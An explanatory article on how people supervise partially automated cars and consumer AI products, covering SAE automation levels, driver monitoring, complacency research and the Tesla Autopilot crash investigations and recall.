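# Human supervision of partially automated driving and consumer AI assistants

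## What a person supervising a consumer AI product is asked to do

Driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise partially automate driving. The car steers and controls its speed while the person in the driver's seat watches the road and stays responsible for safety. Voice assistants, chatbots and AI agents (systems that take actions for a user, such as buying, sending or deleting) divide the work in a similar way, with the product doing most of the task and the user having to catch its errors. This duty to notice when an automated product is wrong and step in is called supervision. Psychologists and engineers studied it in cockpits and control rooms decades before it reached private cars.

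### Who does what in a partially automated car

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering association that writes standards for the vehicle industry. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, from none at Level 0 to full automation at Level 5. Partial driving automation is Level 2.

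| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving and supervises constantly |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed together | Supervises constantly and takes over whenever safety requires it |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | Does all the driving under limited conditions | Drives when the system requests it |
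| 4, High Driving Automation | Does all the driving under limited conditions | Has no duty to take over |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicles in the United States, uses the same words on its chart for the driver's duty at Levels 1 and 2: "You drive, you monitor." But in practice, a Level 1 driver still works either the wheel or the pedals, while a Level 2 car takes over both, so the driver may go many miles with nothing to do except watch.

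The larger change comes at Level 3, where the system has to notice trouble and ask the driver to take control. At Level 2, the driver must be ready to do so "with or without warning", according to *Levels of Automation* by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group. The group says that some Level 3 features may let a driver read, send emails or watch a video, provided the driver stays available to resume control. A driver who looks at a phone may therefore still be doing the job properly at Level 3, but not at Level 2.

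A level describes the role that the design assigns to the person, regardless of what the person does. In SAE's example, a driver who neglects the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. A level also does not measure the car's skill. The commentary *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* points out that a car that turns at junctions and stops for red lights remains at Level 2 as long as its manufacturer says that a human supervisor is responsible for safety. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it acts only for a moment.

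### How a car judges attention

Because the driver must pay attention, carmakers fit driver monitoring systems, which use sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is attentive and issue alerts when the driver is not. Two methods are common. Steering-wheel torque sensing infers engagement from the small turning forces a hand exerts on the wheel. A driver-facing camera estimates where the eyes and head are pointing.

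The 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E monitors drivers through both steering torque and a camera. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) gives the timings. It is a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes and can recommend changes but not require them. In the mode that requires hands on the wheel, the first torque alert appears after 15 seconds without steering input. The camera works in both the hands-on and hands-free modes, and its software treats a driver as distracted after five continuous seconds of looking away from the road. Looking forward for 0.2 seconds resets that timer. At 70 mph, a car travels about 510 feet in five seconds and about 1,540 feet in 15.

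Both methods measure attention indirectly. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a text message, or look at the road without noticing that the car ahead has stopped. The camera comes closer to measuring attention, because drivers have to look at the road to see what is happening, but it cannot confirm that they have registered a hazard.

### Watching, approving and checking

A person can supervise a consumer AI product by watching it work, approving its actions before it takes them, or checking the results afterwards. These tasks differ in what the person must do, and differ greatly in how much time the person has to do it.

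A Level 2 driver has to watch both the road and the car's response to it, which is difficult because the error is often an omission, such as not starting to brake. She also has to know which functions are on and roughly where the system's operational design domain (the roads, speeds and conditions it was designed for) ends. Then she has to steer or brake in the time traffic allows. If she is traveling at 70 mph and a stopped vehicle comes into view 500 feet ahead, she has a little under five seconds, and she may spend part of that waiting to see whether the system will respond.

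An AI agent can instead stop and show an approval prompt, a request that the user allow or refuse an action the agent is about to take, such as sending a message or deleting a folder. The user sees only a description of the action. She must know what it will do and whether that matches what she wanted, and she responds with a click. The agent waits, so in principle she can take as long as she likes, but the time she spends reading reduces the time the agent saves her. After many harmless prompts, people may start approving them unread, a habit known as approval fatigue.

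A chatbot's user supervises it only by checking its finished answers, where a wrong sentence can look just like a right one. To find an error, she needs another source or enough knowledge of the subject to be suspicious, and then she has to correct the answer or discard it. The check is not urgent unless somebody has already acted on the answer. But a thorough check can take as long as doing the work by hand, so a user who checks everything gains little from the product.

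### Why monitoring is hard

Watching has been studied the longest, mostly in aviation. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. An earlier technical report from the team, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes the procedure for an experiment with 24 adults.

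Each person had three jobs on one screen. Two were manual jobs, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick and pumping fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady. The third was watching four gauges, which software mostly did for them. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a pointer drifted away from its normal position. Usually the software detected the fault, lit a red warning and corrected it within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds from the start of the fault to notice the pointer and press a key. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the two manual jobs. They also said the software was not completely reliable and participants had to supervise it.

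The pattern of the software's failures differed between participants. Half used software with constant reliability, which caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%) for some participants and 9 (56.25%) for the rest. The other half used software with variable reliability, which switched between those two rates every ten minutes. The team predicted that constant reliability would make people complacent, even if the software was not very good. They drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, in which a person forms a view of something when they first encounter it and each uneventful encounter afterwards confirms that view.

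The groups' detection rates were close in the first ten minutes and did not differ significantly, but they did in each of the eleven later blocks. After the fourth block, people using automation with variable reliability were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while detection under constant reliability stayed low. For the last twenty minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off, so participants had to catch every fault themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but still detected fewer faults than the variable-reliability group.

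Several checks make other explanations of the result less likely. Both groups had detected faults equally well under manual control beforehand. Their reaction times and their scores on the joystick and fuel tasks did not differ, so the better monitors had not neglected their other work. The 1993 article also found that when watching the gauges was the only job, people did it very efficiently, whatever the automation's reliability. They monitored poorly when they had other tasks to do at the same time. That may be why a 1989 study by Thackray and Touchstone did not find the effect. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, says that people in that study monitored a simulated air traffic display with an automated aid and had nothing else to do. They responded slowly to the aid's first failure but faster to the second. Prinzel also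 reports a 1997 replication of the constant-reliability effect in which the experimenters moved the gauges to the centre of the screen. People still missed the failures, so an awkward viewing position does not explain the misses.

The experiment is an imperfect guide to cars and chatbots because the groups were small and the software failed two to seven times in ten minutes, far more often than any product a company could sell. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency would still limit performance when reliability was between 99% and 100%. Later simulator work supports them. When the system failed only once in three sessions, people monitored it poorly, and they got worse as they gained experience with it. Month-long field trials provide some evidence from real roads.

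Ten years before that experiment, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that the problem lies in the job itself. She was writing about process plants, with examples from flight decks. She began from the premise that designers automate what they can and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks, typically watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. She then examined what those tasks demand of the operator.

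A supervisor is asked, among other things, to stay vigilant. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge concluded from studies going back to 1950 that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the source instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't ensure attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Likewise, a driver may keep a hand on the steering wheel without watching the road.

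Taking over is also difficult. Manual skill fades without practice, yet the operator has to step in when something has gone wrong and the task requires more skill than usual. She also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. For drivers, fading skill is probably the lesser problem, since most of them also drive by hand. Not knowing what has been happening is more serious, because a driver who looks up from a screen at 70 mph has very little time to work out which lanes are free.

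A company often installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then asks the operator to confirm that those decisions are right. Bainbridge called this an impossible task, because if human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear how it can be good enough to overrule one. Much the same problem arises with chatbots, since users usually ask a question because they do not know the answer. The point applies less well to driving, where an ordinary driver who is watching the road can see that the car ahead has stopped.

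In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the existing research. They found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. They also reviewed automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated aid's advice in place of one's own judgment. This bias leads people to miss problems the aid did not flag (errors of omission) and to follow wrong advice (errors of commission). It also affects experts, and according to them, neither training nor instructions prevent it. Attention plays a central part in both complacency and automation bias. These findings are a problem for makers of consumer products, who cannot select or train their customers and rely heavily on instructions in an owner's manual or a line of text under a chat window.

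Changing the design is a more promising remedy, but it may not work. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, since they would then stop trusting the system. She also cited a study in which computer aid made overall performance worse because operators kept making the decisions themselves, so checking the computer only added to their work. She used "irony" to mean a solution that enlarges the problem it was meant to solve. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends this idea to the main approaches of human factors as a discipline: training, procedures, design and more automation.

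### Complacency, overreliance, mode confusion and misuse

Accident reports and court papers use several words for a supervisor's failure, and the words point to different causes and different remedies.

Automation complacency is poorer monitoring of an automated system by a person who has come to expect it to work. Overreliance is depending on a system for more than it can do, as when a driver expects a lane-following system to stop at a red light. The two often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A complacent driver may know the system's limits and still not be watching the road, while an overreliant driver may see the red light and wait for the car to brake. Better information about those limits might help the overreliant driver but would probably do little for the complacent one.

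Mode confusion is a user's mistaken belief about which functions are switched on. It could arise in the Mach-E. NTSB explains that when a driver in hands-free mode presses the accelerator and exceeds 80 mph, the system automatically switches to the mode that requires hands on the wheel and shows a different icon on the instrument panel. A driver who missed the icon would still be following the hands-free rules. Drivers can also turn off automatic emergency braking and still use partial automation, so someone who takes over driving mid-trip could be relying on emergency braking that is off until the trip ends.

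Misuse is use against the instructions. It can be deliberate, as when a driver knows she should watch the road but picks up her phone anyway. Misuse is foreseeable if the maker could have expected it and designed for it. Some human-factors writing applies "misuse" to overreliance itself, which blurs the difference between a mistake and a choice. In its probable-cause finding for a fatal 2024 crash in Philadelphia, the NTSB attributed the driver's distraction to both overreliance on the hands-free system and misuse of it.

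"Complacency" is the most disputed of these terms because it sounds like a character flaw. The coding manual for NASA's aviation incident reports defined it as self-satisfaction resting on an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". But the assumption may be justified. If a person has three tasks and the gauges rarely need attention, it is sensible to check them seldom. She will then miss some failures even if she divides her attention as well as anyone could. On this view, a missed failure does not show complacency unless someone has worked out how often she should have checked. The 1992 procedure gives the objection some support, since the experimenters had told participants to concentrate on the other two tasks.

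The results only partly fit the objection. A person who was rationing attention sensibly would look more often at gauges that needed attention seven times in ten minutes than at gauges that needed it twice. Yet Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two constant-reliability subgroups, though these were so small that the study could have missed a real difference. The variable-reliability group also caught far more failures without doing measurably worse at its other work, which suggests that the constant-reliability group had attention to spare. The objection is much stronger as a point about blame. If most sensible people stop watching a system that seldom fails, its maker can predict that they will, and calling the driver complacent ignores the responsibility of whoever designed the job.

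### When fewer errors mean more harm

A product that fails less often gives its user less reason to watch, so improving it can either reduce or increase total harm. Suppose an assistant files expense claims. The old version makes 100 errors in every 10,000 claims, and its user catches 90% of them, so 10 get through. The new version makes only 20 errors. If the user now catches 60%, 8 get through, and total harm still falls. If she catches 40%, 12 get through, and the new version does more harm than the old one despite making a fifth as many errors. The two versions do equal harm if she catches 50% of the new version's errors.

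Total harm is *e* × (1 − *c*) × *h*, where *e* is the number of errors in a given amount of work, *c* is the share the user catches, and *h* is the average harm from an error that gets through. If *h* stays fixed, harm falls whenever *e* shrinks by a larger factor than the missed share, 1 − *c*, grows. In the example, errors fell fivefold, so harm falls as long as the missed share, which was 10%, stays below 50%. The missed share cannot exceed 100%, ten times its old value, so a version with fewer than 10 errors per 10,000 claims does less harm than the old one even if the user checks nothing.

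The flight simulation offers one real comparison between more and less reliable software. The two constant-reliability subgroups caught similar shares of the failures, so people whose software failed twice per block would have missed fewer than those whose software failed seven times. Both versions were far less reliable than a consumer product.

Two of the example's assumptions favor the new version. First, the example holds *h* fixed, but the errors that remain after an improvement may be the strange ones that do more harm. If each does twice as much harm as before, the 8 that get through at a 60% catch rate do as much harm as 16 did. Second, it holds the amount of work fixed, but people use a good product more. At the same catch rate, a 25% rise in the number of claims brings the errors that get through back to 10. A maker can often measure *e* in its own tests, but to estimate *c* it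 has to find the errors that users missed, which users are least likely to report.

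## Tesla Autopilot and the hands-on-wheel test of attention, 2015–2024

Tesla released Autopilot, its partial driving automation system, in October 2015. *Why Tesla Autopilot is being recalled* (Associated Press, 2023) reports that Mercedes, Audi and Volvo already sold cars that could stay in a lane and keep their distance from traffic ahead, and that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted automatic lane changes as Autopilot's innovation. Autopilot measured torque on the steering wheel to check whether the driver was engaged. US investigators spent much of the next eight years examining crashes in which drivers had passed that test without watching the road.

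### What the car did and what Tesla asked of the driver

Autopilot's two main functions were Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which held a set speed and slowed the car behind slower vehicles, and Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. Drivers could use the two together wherever the system detected lane markings. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a report on a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, divides Tesla's limits on their use into hard constraints, which the software enforced, and soft constraints, which were only instructions.

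Autopilot's hard constraints mostly concerned speed. It would go up to 90 mph on roads that Tesla's software classed as "preferred", up to 5 mph over the speed limit on roads without a center divider, and up to 45 mph where it could not detect the speed limit. The driver also had to wear a seat belt.

In the owner's manual, Tesla limited Autosteer to highways and limited-access roads (roads that traffic joins and leaves by ramps) "with a fully attentive driver", and required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel at all times. The manual's ten pages on driver assistance contained 16 warnings and 4 cautions. The software did not enforce the road restriction, and it enforced the hands-on-wheel rule only loosely.

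The weight of a driver's hands on the wheel was normally enough to register as torque. If the car detected no torque for long enough, it displayed a message telling the driver to hold the wheel. If the driver did not respond, it sounded a chime, then a louder chime, then displayed a final message, and then slowed to a stop in its lane with the hazard lights flashing. Drivers could restart the sequence as often as they liked by touching the wheel.

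Above 45 mph, the version on the road in early 2016 showed its first message only after one to five minutes without torque on the steering wheel, depending on conditions such as whether there was a vehicle ahead. A car at 70 mph covers almost six miles in five minutes. At 45 mph or less, the message appeared only on fairly sharp bends. A driver who learned the rules from the warnings rather than the manual could reasonably have concluded that an occasional touch was enough.

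Some owners defeated the sensor so that the car registered hands on the wheel when there were none. But inattentive drivers had little need to do that, because the warnings already left them so much time with their hands off the wheel.

### Williston, 2016

On the afternoon of May 7, 2016, a 40-year-old man was driving a Tesla Model S east on US-27A, a four-lane divided highway with side roads and driveways opening onto it. A little under two minutes before the crash, he set the cruise speed to 74 mph, 9 mph over the limit, and did nothing further to control the car. A truck coming the other way turned left across his lanes. Neither he nor the car braked or steered to avoid it, and the car struck the trailer at 74 mph and passed underneath. The impact tore off the roof and killed him.

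The car was not designed to recognize traffic crossing its path, so Autopilot did not slow down, and neither the collision warning nor automatic emergency braking activated. That left the driver as the only safeguard. The NTSB calculated from the car's speed and the shape of the road that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other.

According to the car's records, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip and detected his hands on the wheel seven times, for a total of 25 seconds. He received the first visual warning seven times and the first chime six times, but always responded before the second chime. He could therefore meet Autopilot's requirements by touching the wheel for about 1% of the time it was on. Investigators could not determine what he was doing instead of watching the road. They found no evidence that he was using a phone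 or computer when he crashed, but they could not rule it out because his phone and one of his laptops were damaged.

Florida police cited the truck driver for failing to yield, and the NTSB listed that failure first in its finding of probable cause, combined with the car driver's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". In the board's view, Autopilot's design contributed to the overreliance by letting the car driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla had warned against. The board also concluded that steering-wheel torque is a poor measure of driver engagement.

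The NTSB then recommended that Tesla and five other makers of Level 2 cars (BMW, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Volkswagen and Volvo) build in safeguards that confine such systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also recommended that they find more effective ways to sense whether the driver is engaged and to alert drivers who are not. The first recommendation was technically possible at the time, because a car with satellite positioning and map data can tell what kind of road it is on.

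In a concurring statement, board member Christopher Hart argued that instructions were not enough. Very few owners read the manual, he wrote, and people who borrow a car are even less likely to. Those who do read it may forget it, or may test how much the car can do. The instruction was also ambiguous, since US-27A is arguably a highway.

NHTSA had opened a defect investigation after the crash and had already closed it in January 2017. It found no defect in Autopilot or the automatic braking, and no case in which they had failed to perform as designed. That result is compatible with the NTSB's finding, because the NTSB objected to the design itself, which needed an attentive driver but did little to keep the driver attentive.

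In September 2016, Tesla changed the warnings so that the first alert on preferred roads came after two minutes without torque on the steering wheel at speeds above 45 mph, or three minutes if the car was following another vehicle. Drivers who drew three alerts lost Autosteer for an hour or until they restarted the car. Under this rule, the driver at Williston, who drew six chimes in 37 minutes, would have lost Autosteer before the crash. Drivers could still avoid the alerts by touching the wheel every couple of minutes.

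### Mountain View, 2018

On the morning of March 23, 2018, an Apple software engineer, aged 38, was driving a Tesla Model X to work on US-101 in Mountain View, California, when it crashed. Autopilot had been on for almost 19 minutes. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash from the car's records.

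The car was following another vehicle at about 65 mph, with the cruise speed set to 75. Ahead, a left-hand exit split from the highway. The gore between them, a widening triangle of pavement that vehicles are not meant to enter, ended at a concrete barrier. When the car was 5.9 seconds from the barrier, Autosteer turned it left into the gore. Two seconds later the car no longer detected a vehicle in front of it, so it began to accelerate toward the set speed. The car hit the crash cushion in front of the barrier at about 71 mph. Again, the car gave no collision warning and did not brake. The driver did not brake or steer, and he died in hospital.

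A strategy game was open in the foreground on his phone, and the phone's data use during the last eleven minutes was consistent with online play. According to the phone's logs, the same game was also active during his commute on each of the four previous mornings.

He also knew about the fault that killed him. His family and a friend said Autopilot had steered toward that gore many times, and four days before the crash he texted the friend that it had almost led him to hit the median again. The car's records contain two earlier incidents, on February 27 and March 19, that appear to have happened at the same place. Both times the car detected his hands on the wheel, and he steered back within two seconds. Better information about Autopilot's limits would probably not have saved him, since he had already caught the error at least twice. He was probably looking at his phone when he missed it.

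Autopilot could not distinguish between those days. It had given him two visual alerts and one chime earlier in the drive, but none in the last 15 minutes, although his hands were off the wheel several times for more than ten seconds. The software allowed three minutes without hands on the wheel on that type of road. Over the whole trip, the car detected his hands for about two-thirds of the time that Autopilot was on, compared with about 1% at Williston. Judged by torque, he was far more engaged than the Williston driver, but he also did nothing to prevent the crash.

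The NTSB named two probable causes. Autopilot steered the car into the gore because of the system's limitations, and the driver did not respond because he was distracted, likely by the game, and relied too much on Autopilot. The board found that ineffective monitoring of the driver contributed by facilitating his "complacency and inattentiveness". It also found that he would most likely have survived if the crash cushion had been working. Another car had crushed the cushion 11 days earlier, and the state had not yet replaced it.

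In June 2018 Tesla again shortened the delay before its warnings and tied it to speed. The first alert now came after 60 seconds without torque on the wheel at 25 mph and after 10 seconds at 90 mph, or sooner in some cases when the car could not find a normal lane line. The NTSB still thought this too slow to prevent most crashes. European regulations required a visual warning within 15 seconds, and Tesla told the NTSB that it designed its cars there to comply. A 15-second limit would not have saved the Mountain View driver, because less than six seconds passed between the steering error and the impact. A short limit could help only indirectly, by making it harder to play a game in the minutes before a failure. A driver-facing camera addresses distraction more directly, and the 2018 Cadillac CT6 already had one.

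### The dispute over suitable roads

By 2020, the other five carmakers had answered the NTSB's 2017 recommendations, but Tesla had not formally replied. During the Mountain View investigation, Tesla told the board that limits on the operational design domain do not apply to Level 2 systems, "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It said drivers could use Autopilot safely on divided and undivided roads as long as they stayed attentive and ready to take control.

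Tesla's claim follows from the definition of Level 2, which makes the driver responsible. It may be true as stated, since an attentive driver would probably have seen the truck at Williston and slowed down. But it depends on drivers staying attentive, which decades of research on monitoring had shown people often fail to do. The NTSB replied that the misuse was foreseeable, and that Tesla had created "a system designed to fail" by relying on drivers to be attentive at all times and to know where the system was suitable.

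A crash at Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019 strengthened the board's case. A truck pulled out of a private driveway and across a highway, and a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot hit its trailer at 68 mph. As at Williston, neither the driver nor the car reacted. Tesla had designed Autopilot for roads without cross-traffic, but more than 34 roads and driveways met this highway within the surrounding five miles. If the software had prevented Autopilot from engaging there, the man would have been driving the car himself.

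The same restriction would not have prevented the Mountain View crash, which happened on a divided highway with ramps, although the lane markings were faded. Limiting where Autopilot can be used removes some of the hazards it cannot handle, but drivers still have to watch the road wherever it is allowed, so the board also wanted better driver monitoring.

The NTSB could not compel either change. It had asked NHTSA to verify that carmakers were limiting their systems to suitable roads. NHTSA answered that it had no plans to develop a way to check this, and that it would act if it identified a trend of safety defects. The board called this misguided because it meant waiting for crashes. In 2020 the board asked NHTSA to evaluate whether the foreseeable misuse of Autopilot made the system an unreasonable risk. It also asked NHTSA to work with SAE on performance standards for driver monitoring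 and then make those standards compulsory.

### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

NHTSA opened a new investigation in August 2021, after Teslas on Autopilot repeatedly struck stationary police cars, fire engines and other vehicles attending earlier accidents. It upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22002, in June 2022. Carrier Management (2022) reported that, on average, an approaching driver could have seen the accident scene for eight seconds before impact, and that Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact. A handover that late gives a distracted driver almost no chance to respond.

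The investigation eventually covered 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), staff examined video, data logs and the cars' event recorders in depth for 446 crashes up to August 2022. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's own accounts, with video and logs for some. They then sorted all the crashes by type.

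| What happened | Crashes | Fatal crashes | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 | Kept |
| The Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 | Kept |
| The driver's steering switched Autosteer off, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 | Kept |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 | Set aside |
| There was too little information to judge | 131 | 4 | Set aside |
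| The crash was unrelated, or Autopilot was not fully engaged | 81 | 7 | Set aside |
| The car was using a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious software | 75 | 1 | Set aside |
| Other | 37 | 0 | Set aside |
| Total | 956 | 29 | |

NHTSA therefore based its conclusions on 467 crashes, a little under half of those it reviewed. These included 13 of the 29 fatal crashes. All 13 were frontal collisions, and they killed 14 people.

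To find out whether drivers could have avoided these collisions, investigators estimated how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. They had enough data for 109 of the frontal crashes in the in-depth group. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them (54%), including 19 where it was visible for ten seconds or more. It was visible for between two and five seconds in another 42, and for less than two seconds in 8. NHTSA noted that even in the crashes with the least warning, a prompt response could have reduced the severity.

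Most drivers responded late or not at all. In 135 incidents with records of the driver's actions, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than one second before impact, and 78% either did not steer or steered less than one second before impact. A fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023 closely resembled the one at Williston seven years earlier. A Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural road, and NHTSA judged that an attentive driver could have seen the truck in time.

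These drivers crashed even though they met Tesla's criteria for engagement. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation in 2022, it had detailed data on eleven of the collisions at accident scenes. All eleven cars had registered hands on the wheel before impact, and nine had issued no attention alert before the final minute. Yet none of the drivers took evasive action between five and two seconds before the crash. The sensor was probably working as Tesla intended, but it measured whether drivers had touched the wheel recently. To avoid a stopped fire engine, they had to be looking at the road in the few seconds before they reached it.

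In the 111 crashes that followed an accidental override, the driver had turned the wheel with enough force to switch off Autosteer, but the cruise control stayed on. The car then held its speed with nobody steering and drifted out of its lane. In the in-depth group, 43 of the 55 crashes of this type came less than five seconds after the override. These crashes are a clear example of mode confusion, since the drivers apparently believed the car was still steering itself.

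The same design also discouraged drivers from steering. Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to turn the wheel, and Autosteer turned off if the driver persisted. The other Level 2 systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer, paused lane centering while he did so, and then resumed by themselves. A Tesla driver who wanted to move over slightly to give a cyclist room had to overcome the resistance and then switch Autosteer back on. Drivers also had to apply regular torque to the wheel to pass the attention test, but too much would turn Autosteer off. The easiest way to pass the test and keep Autosteer on was to rest a hand on the wheel without steering.

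NHTSA compared Tesla with its competitors on this and other points, such as how easily drivers could turn the system on and where it would operate. It called Tesla "an industry outlier" because it had paired a weak system for keeping drivers engaged with a permissive one for driving the car. The weak system might have been tolerable in a car that did little of the driving, since the driver would have been busy anyway, and the permissive one might have been tolerable if the car had required frequent attention. NHTSA also said that the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much.

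NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the investigation, concluded that this mismatch had created "a critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, and that the gap had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. In 2017 NHTSA had found no defect because the system performed as designed, but in 2024 it treated drivers' predictable use of the system as part of the design.

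The evidence does not establish whether Autopilot made driving more dangerous overall. NHTSA explained that it lacked a reliable crash rate because Tesla largely received automatic reports only of crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in just 18% of the crashes that US police record. Competitors mostly waited for customers to report crashes, so comparing crash counts would have been unfair to Tesla. NHTSA relied instead on the circumstances of each crash. A sample of crashes also leaves out every time a driver noticed an error and corrected it, as the Mountain View driver did at least twice. The 82% figure therefore describes only drivers who crashed, and the share of Autopilot's errors that drivers caught remains unknown. But NHTSA did not need a crash rate or that share to show that the attention test was failing.

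### The recall and the query into whether it worked

NHTSA discussed its findings with Tesla in late 2023. Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis, Digital Dealer reported, but on December 5 it agreed to a voluntary recall. Tesla's filing a week later, contained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838*, covered 2,031,220 cars and listed the affected component as all versions of Autosteer before the fix. Tesla stated in the filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

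The remedy was a software update that, according to Tesla's description quoted by Teslarati, varied with the car's hardware. It made visual alerts more prominent and Autosteer simpler to switch on and off. It added checks when the driver engaged Autosteer, when the car was outside controlled-access highways, and when it approached traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to show "continuous and sustained driving responsibility" would eventually lose access to Autosteer temporarily.

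The simpler controls and clearer display addressed mode confusion, and the suspensions gave drivers a stronger reason to respond to warnings. But the NTSB had asked since 2017 for safeguards that would limit use, and the update only added checks on unsuitable roads. A driver on a highway like the one at Williston could apparently still turn Autosteer on.

Tesla had installed the update on about 1.82 million cars by its first quarterly report in May 2024, and NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) puts the total at 2,007,492, or almost 99% of the recalled cars, as of January 2026. These figures count cars that received the software and don't measure whether their drivers became more attentive.

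NHTSA opened a query, RQ24009, into whether the recall had worked on April 25, 2024, the same day it closed its investigation EA22002. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) gives the reasons for doubt. The agency had identified 20 crashes of the three types it had kept in its analysis, all in cars that already had the update, and recorded no injuries or deaths in them. Tesla had said that part of the remedy required the owner to opt in and that a driver could easily reverse it. This makes that part a weak protection against misuse, because the drivers most inclined to misuse the system are presumably the least likely to opt in. Tesla had also released other updates that seemed to address the same problems but had not included them in the recall.

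NHTSA's own tests added to its concern. *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (PropertyCasualty360, 2024) quotes a letter to Tesla in which the agency reported that, with the camera obscured, it could not identify any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. In that condition, the car presumably had to rely on the steering wheel alone. If so, the recall had made the alerts easier to notice, but the hands-on-wheel test still took as long to detect an inattentive driver.

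The same kinds of crash continued after the update. Twenty crashes among some two million cars are not enough evidence to tell whether it reduced the crash rate, especially as NHTSA did not publish the number of miles driven with it. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a conclusion, so the query is probably still open as of late 2026.

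## Month-long field trials of drivers getting used to partial automation

Field trials study ordinary driving, whereas crash investigations start with drivers who failed to notice an error. Researchers lend people a car with cameras inside, let them use it as their own for a month, and then review the video to see what each driver's hands and eyes were doing. The best-known trials come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by US car insurers, and the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. These trials can show whether drivers pay less attention as they get used to partial automation, but they are far too small to show whether those drivers crash more. Answering that question requires insurance claims and police records.

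### Twenty-nine drivers in two Volvos

Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021), in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, followed ten volunteers who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, which adds steering to keep the car centered in its lane. Drivers were supposed to keep their hands on the wheel while using Pilot Assist, which checked for them by measuring torque on the wheel, as Autopilot did. The team counted drivers as disengaged when they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel, and used their manual driving as the baseline. The longer people used Pilot Assist, the more often they disengaged. With adaptive cruise control alone, they disengaged about as often as in manual driving, or less.

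IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) announced these findings, but the institute later found errors in how analysts had coded the Volvo footage. The team recoded all of it and dropped ten other drivers, in Range Rover Evoques, whose data had not gone through the same checks. According to the correction, the Volvo drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

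The second figure is a ratio of small numbers. A later analysis of the same ten drivers found that they had both hands off the wheel 6.2% of the time with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks, against 0.6% in manual driving. The odds ratio for that comparison was 17.4 (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 88). The odds ratio for the change from the first two weeks to the last two was smaller, at 9.6, so the correction probably mislabels a comparison with manual driving as a change over time.

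That later analysis, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), keeps the original ten drivers as group A and adds ten in group B and nine in group C, for a total of 29 volunteers. A journal published it in 2025 as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. The 2021 paper and these two versions therefore describe one trial and do not independently confirm one another.

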